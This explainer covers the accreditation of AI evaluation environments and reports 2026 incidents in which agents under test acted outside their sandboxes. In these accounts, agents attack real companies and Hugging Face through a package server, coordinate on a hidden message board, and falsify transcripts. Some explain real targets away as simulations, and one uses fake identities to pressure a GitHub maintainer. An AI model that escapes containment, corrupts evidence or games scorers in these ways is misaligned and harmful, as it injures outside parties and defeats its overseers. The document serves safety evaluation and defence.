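# Accrediting AI evaluation environments against tampering by the systems under test

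## What evaluation environments are and what accreditation means

An AI evaluation environment is the machines, software and procedures people use to test an AI system. Developers, governments and commercial testers use these environments to find out what a system can do, or how it behaves, before anybody relies on it. For a chatbot that only answers questions, the environment can be just a list of questions, a way of marking the answers and a file for the results. But many systems are now agents, in which a model chooses actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and software carries them out. An agent needs something to act on, so its testers have to supply a working computer. They also have to make sure that the agent affects only that computer and that the test result is accurate.

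Accreditation is an older practice from outside AI, in which a recognised authority examines a laboratory and states that it is competent to do a specified kind of work. Customers rely on that statement instead of inspecting the laboratory themselves. The usual worry is that laboratory staff may be careless or biased. In AI evaluation, the system under test may also interfere with the measurement. This worry stopped being hypothetical in 2026, when agents under test at several organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), took actions that their operators had not intended. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these incidents.

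### One test, from task to published score

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a model can repair a faulty web service. It writes a task consisting of a folder of faulty source code, an instruction to repair the fault, and a set of checks that a repaired service should pass. It also chooses the system under test, meaning a model, the instructions given to it, and the tools it may use, such as a command line and a file editor. The same model may score higher with a better editor, so a result applies to the whole system, not to the model alone.

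The faulty code goes into a sandbox, the part of the environment that restricts what the system under test can reach. The sandbox is typically a container (an isolated group of processes that shares the host machine's operating system) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), plus rules about which network addresses the system under test may contact.

The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how this works in Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework that AISI built and uses for its tests. When the model issues a command, Inspect, which also runs outside, executes it inside the sandbox and returns the output to the model, which then issues the next command. Nothing happens inside the sandbox unless Inspect initiates it. But a program outside must read the output, which the agent may have shaped,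 and AISI identifies this return path as a possible future line of attack on Inspect's own code.

How tight the sandbox should be depends on the task. AISI's protocol classifies isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools and code the model may use), host (whether the model can escape to or compromise the machine running the sandbox) and network (which outside systems the model can contact). The laboratory can block all network access for the repair task, which doesn't need the internet, but not for a test of online research, which does.

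While the agent works, monitors watch its commands and network traffic, and an operator can stop the run. Afterwards the scorer, which may be a program, another model or a person, turns the run into a result. Here it starts the repaired service, runs the checks and records a pass or a fail. The records include the transcript, the logs and a run manifest, which lists the versions, configuration, permissions and approvals for that run. The laboratory repeats this over many faults and publishes a percentage, which is often the only part outsiders see.

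The evaluation environment is everything here except the system under test. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, uses a near-synonym in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), "AI testing harness", which includes the controls, tools, monitoring, workflows and infrastructure around the agent. The word "harness" is awkward because many engineers use it for the software that gives a model its tools, and that software is part of the system under test.

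### The sandbox as eight components

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, put the same apparatus into a formula:

*S* = (*U*, *E*, *B*, *C*, *M*, *I*, *A*, *R*)

The three authors work at Fujitsu Research of Europe, and their example is a warehouse robot on a test stand. The letters also apply to the repair agent with little difficulty.

| Letter | Component | In the repair test |
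|---|---|---|
| *U* | System under test | The model with its instructions, command line and file editor |
| *E* | Environment model | The faulty web service, its database and the simulated customers who call it |
| *B* | Boundary | The virtual machine, the network rules, the limits on credentials |
| *C* | Controllable inputs | Whatever the testers can vary: the fault, the wording of the task, the time limit, misleading notes in the files |
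| *M* | Measurement | The command log, the network monitor and the scorer |
| *I* | Intervention | The operator's stop command, automatic cut-offs, withdrawal of credentials |
| *A* | Evidence artifacts | Transcripts, scores and run manifests |
| *R* | Residual risk | Unknown flaws in the virtual machine software; kinds of fault that the testers never set |

Singh and colleagues call the whole of *S*, including the system under test, a sandbox, whereas in the narrower sense above the sandbox is only *B* and the mechanisms that enforce it. The scorer has no letter of its own and belongs in *M*, where Singh and colleagues put the success measurements in their example of a driving simulator. They also distinguish *C*, everything the testers could vary, from the suite of cases the testers actually ran, and untested combinations go into *R*.

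Given these parts, a published score is shorthand for the claim that in this *S*, under listed assumptions, *U* showed a certain property over the cases the testers ran, with a stated uncertainty. If the repair agent scores 80 per cent, the figure describes that agent, behind that boundary, on those faults.

### Containment breach and evidence corruption

A containment breach occurs when the system under test reaches something outside the boundary that the testers set. For example, a technician might leave a password for the laboratory's backup store in a settings file inside the sandbox. While searching the settings for the fault, the agent could find the password and use it to open another client's backups. This breach would reveal a gap in the boundary *B* and harm a client who had no part in the test.

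Evidence corruption is a change to the score, task, monitor or record that stops the result from showing what it is meant to show. Suppose the checks for a web service that an agent was asked to repair sit in a folder the agent can write to. The agent can rewrite the one check that keeps failing without anything leaving the sandbox, and the scorer then reports a pass although the service is still broken.

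Singh and colleagues, who say "evidentiary corruption", write this second failure as a substitution:

(*E*, *C*, *M*, *A*) → (*E*′, *C*′, *M*′, *A*′)

The primes mark altered versions. The formula omits *U* because tampering can change what people believe about the system under test without changing the system itself. In the example, the agent altered *M*, and *A* then stored the resulting false pass unchanged, so a tamper-proof archive would not have helped.

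Corruption does not always mislead, however. Singh and colleagues grade each kind of evidence that a claim needs as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and they allow the claim no higher grade than its weakest necessary support. Let *e*(*d*) be the grade that evidence of kind *d* deserves, and *ê*(*d*) the grade that a reader would infer from the corrupted record. False assurance then requires

min *ê*(*d*) > min *e*(*d*)

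over every kind of evidence on which the claim depends. To doctor a log that was already strong achieves nothing if the evidence of containment is missing altogether. The corruption has to raise or hide the weakest support, and if several are equally weak, every one of them.

Either failure can happen without the other. An agent can spoil its score without leaving the sandbox, or escape while the monitors still record every step correctly. Both happen when an agent leaves the sandbox to fetch the answer key, because its score then measures access to the key.

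### Why the motive does not matter to the environment

An agent can get a false pass on the repair test without setting out to deceive its testers. Tampering in the narrow sense is deliberate, as when the agent finds the file that the scorer reads and changes it to obtain a pass. But the agent could also leave that file alone and exploit a flaw in the scoring, by writing a service that answers correctly only the few requests that the checks make. Every record would then be genuine, but the score would still be wrong. The agent could also delete the checks by accident when it runs a clean-up command, after which a badly written scorer would find no failures and report success.

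Threats to containment vary in the same way. When AISI released its toolkit, its main concern was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. It was also running tests in which it asked agents to escape, and researching defences against misaligned models that might attack their sandboxes unasked. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, one model in a 2026 incident attacked a real website while believing it was still inside the exercise.

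An environment has to withstand tampering whether or not it is deliberate. A false score is equally misleading whatever produced it, and accidental damage to a server harms its owner as much as deliberate damage does. Testers also can't rely on the system's good motives, because its inclinations are often exactly what they want to discover. An environment that holds only if the system is well disposed assumes the result of the test. Technical controls restrict operations, whatever the motive. For example, an agent that lacks permission to write to the checks cannot change them.

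The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency use a similar definition in voluntary incident practices they published on 16 October 2026. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they define a "control incident" by an agent's significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. The definition does not depend on intent. It is narrower than what an environment has to survive, since it leaves out an escape that the testers asked for, and arguably also the service that merely satisfies the checks.

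Motive does matter when weighing evidence that an environment is secure and when deciding what to repair after an incident. An agent that is trying to get out looks for weak points, which accidents hit only by chance, so a thousand runs without an accidental breach are poor evidence that the environment would contain such an agent. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, attributed its 2026 incidents to a failure of operational security and also to its models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Stronger isolation addresses the first cause but not the second.

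### Validation, certification, accreditation, attestation

To validate an environment is to show that it does its job for a stated use. Singh and colleagues separate this from verification, which checks an implementation against its specification. Verification of the repair test would confirm that the network rules on the machine are the rules in the plan. Validation would establish whether an agent of a given ability stays inside under those rules, and whether a pass means a working service. An environment can match a bad plan perfectly. (Usage varies: Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, call the confirmation of any specific claim "verification".)

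Anyone can validate an environment, including the laboratory that built it, and calling an environment "validated" is uninformative without specifics. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) lists what a containment claim should state: the configuration, tools, privileges, routes out to a network, threat model, and a measured or justified bound on escape for that setting.

In certification, a third party states that a product, process or management system meets written requirements. Unlike validation, certification therefore depends on requirements that have already been written down.

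Accreditation operates one level higher. A recognised authority states that a laboratory, inspector or certifier is competent for a stated scope. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for organisations that certify AI management systems to the standard ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS would examine the certifiers, which in turn examine companies. In the United States, the accreditation body ANAB has accredited a laboratory for NVIDIA's Halos programme to ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. The laboratory inspects robots and other physical AI systems. ANAB (2026) describes its evaluations as a foundation for future certification, so inspection by the accredited laboratory does not by itself certify a robot. Accreditation also applies only within its stated scope, so a laboratory accredited for measuring toxic language in chatbots is not thereby accredited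 for confining agents that attack networks.

"Attestation" has two senses in this subject. In conformity assessment, which means checking a product, process or body against written requirements, attestation is issuing a statement, such as a certificate, that the requirements are met. In computer security, remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software a machine loaded. This can confirm that the approved sandbox software started, but not that the software will contain the agent.

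Strictly speaking, accreditation applies to a laboratory and its scope, while an environment can only be validated or certified. Ordinary usage is looser. An annex published by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, refers to a product that is "accredited or assessed against a set of criteria", and the headline of The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) uses "certify" for a scheme that accredits firms. This looseness can lead people to assume wrongly that a particular sandbox is sound because the laboratory that configured it is generally competent. The phrase "accredited environment" is convenient, but it is defensible only when it means an environment that an accredited laboratory has validated, and operates, within the scope of its accreditation.

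### Whether any scheme covers evaluation environments

As of mid-November 2026, no publicly announced scheme accredits laboratories, or certifies environments, for resistance to tampering by the system under test. One may still exist, since a government could run such a scheme for its own laboratories without announcing it. Several existing schemes are similar enough to be mistaken for one.

Some schemes accredit testing firms. Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme, run by the AI Verify Foundation, covers firms that try to break the safeguards of their clients' products. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced it in May 2026 for launch by the third quarter. The Straits Times lists the criteria as technical competence, good standing, financial sustainability and operational readiness, but not containment of the tested system. CREST, a non-profit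 accreditation body for cyber security firms, has opened a standard for AI testing that requires evidence of a provider's skill and of the processes and controls behind its work, according to SecurityBrief. Those controls might in principle extend to the provider's own sandboxes, but the standard assesses whether a provider can test AI in client environments, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. A separate CREST module covers firms that use AI in their own penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a client's systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (2026) names the first ten firms to obtain it.

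Other schemes assess products. The British Standards Institution announced three on 14 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, they cover high-risk biometric systems, applications built on language models, and the management of a particular product's risks. None of the three assesses the test environment.

A draft scale for grading sandboxes already exists. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder complains that almost nothing written on agent security scores the containment of a single sandbox, and points to a community taxonomy from March 2026 that grades seven layers of defence, from processor isolation to the audit log. This is a vendor's opinion about a document still under review, and an accreditation scheme would need assessors and somebody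 to oversee them as well as a grading scale.

So far, governments have issued only guidance. The Australian document and the American practices both advise operators to limit an agent's permissions. The advice is sound, but a certifier needs requirements precise enough that two assessors would fail the same laboratory, and "limit permissions" sets no threshold for failure. The international network of government AI institutes completed its first best-practice document on evaluation in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described the institute's work with developers as an effort towards practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and stated that the institute did not wish to mandate requirements.

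Private requirements have moved faster. Anthropic now requires its outside testers to commit to practices that include hardened sandboxes without internet access and continuous monitoring, ITPro reports. Testers must comply to get the work, but no independent authority oversees the arrangement. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed such an authority for auditors of AI companies, with an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Their proposal covers the auditor's competence, so the sandbox would still need a separate test.

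## How AI systems got out of their test environments in 2026

Anthropic tightened its terms for outside testers after a series of incidents in which agents under test acted on real computers and, at AISI, on real people. The fullest public accounts come from Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI. Their main cases all occurred between January and July 2026, during tests of hacking ability. In each case, the testers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, to measure what the model could do without them.

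The agents reached the outside world by different routes. Anthropic's models had an internet connection that nobody had meant to provide. OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a service OpenAI had given them. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, and some agents used it to attack people who had nothing to do with the test.

### An internet connection open by mistake

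Capture-the-flag exercises are a common form of security training in which the player breaks into a target machine and retrieves a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic ran such exercises in environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The prompt described the environment to the model as a simulation without internet access, but did not specify which systems were in scope. But a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the open internet, and neither company knew. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

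Anthropic looked for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own on 21 July. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, halted its cyber evaluations the same day, and by the next day had found three cases among 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access. But the search had missed a set of transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. The four cases involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

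| Model | Runs | What it reached | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | 1 | Third-party systems, after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment by September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target: credentials and a production database | Recognised the company as real and carried on |
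| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software package, then a security vendor's database | Explained the signs away as parts of a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | One company's web application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

In the first three cases that Anthropic disclosed, the models exploited weak passwords, services that required no login, and exposed credentials, none of which took sophisticated techniques.

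Anyone monitoring the Mythos 5 run would have had ample time to intervene. The model reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the malicious package at about its 1,400th. In between, it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register an account with, and looked for money to pay for one. A person watching live would have been unlikely to mistake this for a normal capture-the-flag exercise, but nobody was watching. The public registry's security systems removed the package within about an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that had installed it by then belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to check them.

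None of the victims raised the alarm. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April, and the January case went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, filtered them for signs of internet access, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that remained. The search found the four known cases again and no others of similar severity. Finding the known cases is some evidence that the search works, but it doesn't show how many unknown ones the search would miss. Seven runs among so many transcripts is also not an estimate of how often models misbehave, because in most of those transcripts the model never came into contact with a real target it might attack.

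Irregular had built the environments in all four cases, and Anthropic was not the only developer affected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites the publication's summer report of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor" and treats the affair as a problem in the evaluation supply chain. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI acknowledged an incident involving Irregular and described it as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

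There is less evidence about Meta and Google. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists an August 2026 case in which a Meta model reportedly exploited a vulnerability in a real outside service during a cyber evaluation. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* names Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that have disclosed rogue or undesired behaviour by agents. Neither source establishes how an agent got out, so it would be premature to attribute the Meta and Google cases to the same misconfiguration without a technical account like Anthropic's.

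When several developers rent their test environments from one company, one mistake can affect all of them, and their clean results no longer confirm one another. AISI has also published research with Irregular, on how much computation a cyber evaluation should allow. Renting test environments also divides responsibility. Anthropic wrote that there was no internet access, Irregular built the machines, and neither checked that this was true of the machines. Anthropic says that carefully validating every internet path before the tests began would have helped expose the problem sooner.

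### An unknown flaw in a service the agents could use

OpenAI's agents started in a more restricted environment. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Each ran in its own container, with no direct connection to the internet. They still had to install software, so OpenAI gave them a shared package server, a machine on the company's network that fetches software from public sources and passes it on. The server needs internet access to do this, so anyone who gains control of it can reach the internet too.

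Agents had been attacking this server for two months before the incident. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent that could not download files it needed for its task tried to make the server fetch outside material for it. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded with the same class of attack, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker chooses requests for a server to send. An internal team had seen some of this activity by then. Agents also discovered that they could leave notes for one another on the server. In late June, agents working on ExploitGym used an unknown flaw to gain administrator rights on the server. A monitoring alert on 27 June led responders to that evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

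On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI found the intrusion, took the affected deployment offline, blocked the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to the server's developer. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through another previously unknown flaw. On 9 July, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine containing its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package server instead.

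The agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they broke in using vulnerabilities in the platform's infrastructure and credentials that some of its users had exposed publicly. They ran code on 41 production workers, took full control of at least one production machine, gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from first running code on a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

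Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert drew OpenAI's attention to its package server, but a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure had triggered it. The two companies did not realize that they were probably investigating the same event until 20 July, when credentials in OpenAI's files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. That was 12 days after the agents first reached the internet and a week after the intrusion had ended. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the event publicly on 21 July.

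Replacing the compromised server on 5 July had removed one set of intruders' tools, but new ones kept accumulating in the research environment. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model came across signing material that earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used it to regain administrator access. Material left behind by one test run can therefore change what the next run can do, even if each run begins in a fresh container.

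OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board on the package server and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

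METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. An earlier account, published by Fortune (2026) in July, described the agents as searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the benchmark. The board attracted agents whose tasks were impossible, usually because the vulnerability they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. Within hours these agents had a way to produce the correct flags without doing the work. They held back because they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, and the flags the agents already had would have passed.

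The two explanations are partly compatible. OpenAI's report says that agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions, and some did download private benchmark files. METR's claim is about what mainly drove the collective effort, and it is based on the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. This evidence is substantial, but METR acknowledges its weaknesses. There was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and the data omitted a small part of the activity. The agents under investigation had also falsified entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, always on a small scale. This is evidence corruption in the sense used above, and it affected both the score and material that investigators needed afterwards.

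### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI's test compared an existing cyber range, a simulated network for agents to attack, with a new one. Seven models attempted the challenge in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but the agents had internet access because they needed tools from it and a human attacker would have it too. Neither the developers nor AISI had told the agents to keep away from real people.

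Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. These proportions are weak evidence for ranking the models because the runs were not independent. One Mythos 5 agent was responsible for most of the activity, and later agents found and used the public messages, accounts and files it left.

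In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the change. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents also sent real people files and messages containing code, to get them or their AI coding tools to run it, and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to pick up.

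The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was suspicious of one of the files and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people's vigilance rather than on any technical barrier.

AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test machine through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reviewing the run within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. This response was much faster than in the other cases, but by the time of the alert the agents had been active for up to three days without any monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

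AISI says that no agent escaped its sandbox, and technically it is right. No agent attacked AISI's systems or tried to break out of its virtual machine. The agents used only connections that the machines permitted, but 19 times they acted on things that the testers had not meant them to act on. Whether this was a containment breach depends on whether the boundary is defined by what the machines permit or by what the testers intend. The testers' intent is the more useful definition for people outside the laboratory, because the security of AISI's virtual machines did not help the maintainer of the GitHub project.

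### How far the models' own behaviour was to blame

Anthropic initially said, in July, that its cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as intended. It had told the models that they had no internet access, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. It was also reassured that the research model, its newest, had stopped on its own.

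By September the company had withdrawn much of this. It now said that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever reading of the evidence would let the task continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. It conceded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them.

Experiments with the Mythos 5 transcript explain the change. Anthropic showed each tool output from the run, out of context, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be probable signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly concluded that the system was real in about 1 per cent of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs, but something about the situation kept it from doing so.

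In another experiment, the researchers returned to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, strengthened the evidence that the target was real, and let the model continue. The model said that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of continuations, up from about 11 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model sometimes looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

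The research model stopped its attack in the original run, but that may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run, the model kept attacking in most of the continuations.

Some of the results, however, suggest that the set-up contributed. The original prompts had not said which systems were in scope. When Anthropic added this information just before a harmful action, Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time, whereas it never stopped without it. Three turns after the reminder, the figure had fallen to 40 per cent. The missing instruction therefore mattered, but giving it at the start of a run of 1,881 actions might not have helped much. The set-up explains Opus 4.7's behaviour better than Mythos 5's. Opus 4.7 assumed that a company must be a legitimate target if it had the target's name and could be reached from the exercise, and it attacked far less often when the researchers added clues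 that nobody had authorised the attack.

AISI's own inquiry, published on 23 October, finds fault mainly with the model. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the July evaluation as a simulation. According to the Indian Express, they gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it carry on or asked it whether carrying on would do harm. The model attacked no less often when they edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no part in the evaluation. It often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people.

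Mythos 5 also often argued wrongly that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated targets were real. Honest confusion should produce both kinds of error, and AISI calls the pattern motivated reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, though the pattern was most pronounced in Mythos 5. Anthropic examined the same incident separately. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the transcript, against 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

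All these experiments are limited because the replays are themselves simulations, so a model that says its target is simulated is correct. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated, so they might have held back from a real target.

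Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. This seems the safer policy, given what Mythos 5 did on the real internet while stating that it was in a simulation. The same difficulty makes improvements hard to interpret. Anthropic suspects that its newer models behave better because of changes in training, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the cause is better training or evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Newer models also do not always behave better. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

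OpenAI's case suggests that configuration and model behaviour cannot always be told apart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. But the internal model responsible for most of the attack had undergone training designed to make it persistent, and part of that training happened while the message board and the unintended route to the internet were open. The model may therefore have learned a habit from a fault in its training environment and repeated it in the test.

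All three organisations also describe broken tasks. Agents whose tasks had no solution filled the message board at OpenAI, two of Anthropic's models turned to the internet after failing to reach their intended targets, and a faulty prompt at AISI led some agents to conclude that they could succeed only by going out of scope. But AISI notes that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

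Isolation would have been enough to prevent the harm in Anthropic's cases, which the company believes would not have happened had the environments been offline as intended. The Next Web goes too far when it describes the affair as a supply-chain problem rather than four independent model failures. An open connection explains how Mythos 5 could reach a public registry, but not why it continued for more than a thousand actions after noting that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. Better-behaved models would not make up for poorly isolated environments either, as AISI (2026) stresses in the post that introduces its findings about Mythos 5.

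Most of this evidence comes from organisations that built the models or ran the tests. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four of the company's cases, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI has said it intends to commission a METR review of its own incident.

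## Testing whether the isolation holds

Anthropic and Irregular both believed their test machines were offline, but one request to a public website from inside them would have shown that they were not. Such a request is one part of a longer check. A laboratory first writes down what the agent must not reach and lists every path the agent may use. It then compares the running machines with this description and probes each path from inside. Finally, it lets a capable adversary try to get out. The easier steps come first so that the adversary does not spend time finding a setting that a careful reader would have caught.

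### What the agent must not reach, and what stops it

For the agent that repairs a web service, the statement would name the machine that runs the sandbox, the laboratory's other computers, other clients' data, the public internet, the scorer's checks, and any credential that gives access to one of these. It should also name people. In AISI's July test, a written rule against contacting anyone outside the institute would have visibly conflicted with the agents' open internet access. Writing the statement can expose such a conflict, but it can't show that any machine enforces the rule.

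Enforcement comes in layers, and a strong layer does nothing for a weak one.

Compute isolation separates the agent's commands from the machine that runs them. METR's *Isolation Levels*, part of the documentation for its Hawk evaluation platform, compares several arrangements. In an ordinary container, the agent's commands go to the host's own kernel, the core of its operating system, so an agent that exploits a kernel flaw can control everything on that machine. gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the agent and the host's kernel, so an attack written for the real kernel hits the substitute. A microVM (a small virtual machine) has its own kernel, and an agent that takes over this kernel is still inside the virtual machine.

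The Inspect toolkit, which AISI released in August 2025, offers a comparable choice through three plug-ins. Docker Compose runs containers, Kubernetes simulates larger environments, and Proxmox provides virtual machines for high-risk tests. AISI expects the senior owner and technical leads of each evaluation to choose between them, and it has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's AI testing centre to adopt the tools. On Hawk, a task that needs a graphics processor runs in an ordinary container because none of the hardened arrangements can give the agent one. METR advises compensating with tighter monitoring, no internet access or human approval.

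*Sandboxing*, AISI's current Inspect documentation, warns that an agent with write access to a host folder could rewrite the sandbox's configuration and give later runs more privileges. Inspect therefore blocks writable host folders unless the tester explicitly allows them.

It is hard to write network rules that stop an agent from sending data out. Hawk's sandboxes start without internet access, and testers can then permit named sites. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* acknowledges that such a list does not stop an agent from sending data to a permitted site, for instance by uploading to a package index. Mythos 5 caused its damage through an upload of this kind. Hawk can send the traffic through a proxy, an intermediary that accepts only read requests for most sites, but an agent can still send data out in the address of a request.

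A proxy can also protect credentials. Hawk's proxy adds the password to an outgoing request after it leaves the sandbox, so the agent can use a service without holding the password. The key for the model itself stays with the trusted program outside the sandbox.

None of these layers assesses what the agent does with the access it has. To assess that, METR recommends that a person approve the agent's actions in real time. Monitoring only stops an action if somebody responds to it, and it can have gaps. For example, Hawk's proxy logs its requests, but METR warns that the log can lose records.

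### Rules that the agent can ignore

Many programs read a setting that specifies where to send their internet traffic, and a laboratory can use it to direct traffic through a filter. But an agent can write a program that doesn't read the setting. If nothing else blocks the connection, the filter works only as long as the agent cooperates, and the same is true of an instruction in the prompt.

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by a developer who publishes as georgebuilds, turns this difference into a scale. It covers the six layers described above plus limits on computing resources, and scores each from 0 to 4 for strength, meaning how hard the control is to bypass. The definitions below are based on the fuller wording in TechRadar, and the examples apply them to internet access.

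| Strength | What enforces the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The sandbox has an open connection |
| 1 | The agent's own cooperation | A setting asks programs to use a filter |
| 2 | Software that the agent can't bypass from inside but an operator can reconfigure | A proxy outside the sandbox checks every connection |
| 3 | The kernel, irreversibly once the rule is in place | The kernel refuses to open connections for the agent's processes |
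| 4 | The absence of the resource | The sandbox has no network card |

A second score, from 0 to 3, records how fine-grained the control is, from an on/off switch to a separate policy for each resource. Scoring each layer separately shows where a product is strong in one layer and weak in another. For example, georgebuilds gives E2B, a cloud sandbox service, a 4 for compute isolation but a 1 for credentials, because it stores secrets where the agent can read them. georgebuilds thinks the most common setup, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, gives a false sense of security.

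The taxonomy also recommends stacking products and giving the combination the higher of their scores at each layer. This overrates the combination unless the stronger control covers every path that the weaker one leaves open. A credential proxy, for example, adds nothing if the old password is still in a settings file. The first version covers 26 products, and its scores should be treated with caution because, according to TechRadar's contributor, nearly all of them come from product documentation, not hands-on tests. The project does supply a probe for checking a running sandbox.

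The OpenAI incident shows a more basic limit of strength scores. They measure how hard it is to break a rule, so a score can be high even when a service the rule permits has a serious flaw. TechRadar's contributor tried to score that environment from public statements and tentatively gave the network layer a 2, assuming the proxy ran inside the sandbox. But OpenAI says the package server was outside the agents' containers, and the agents got out by taking over this permitted service, not by breaking the network rules.

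### Listing the permitted paths

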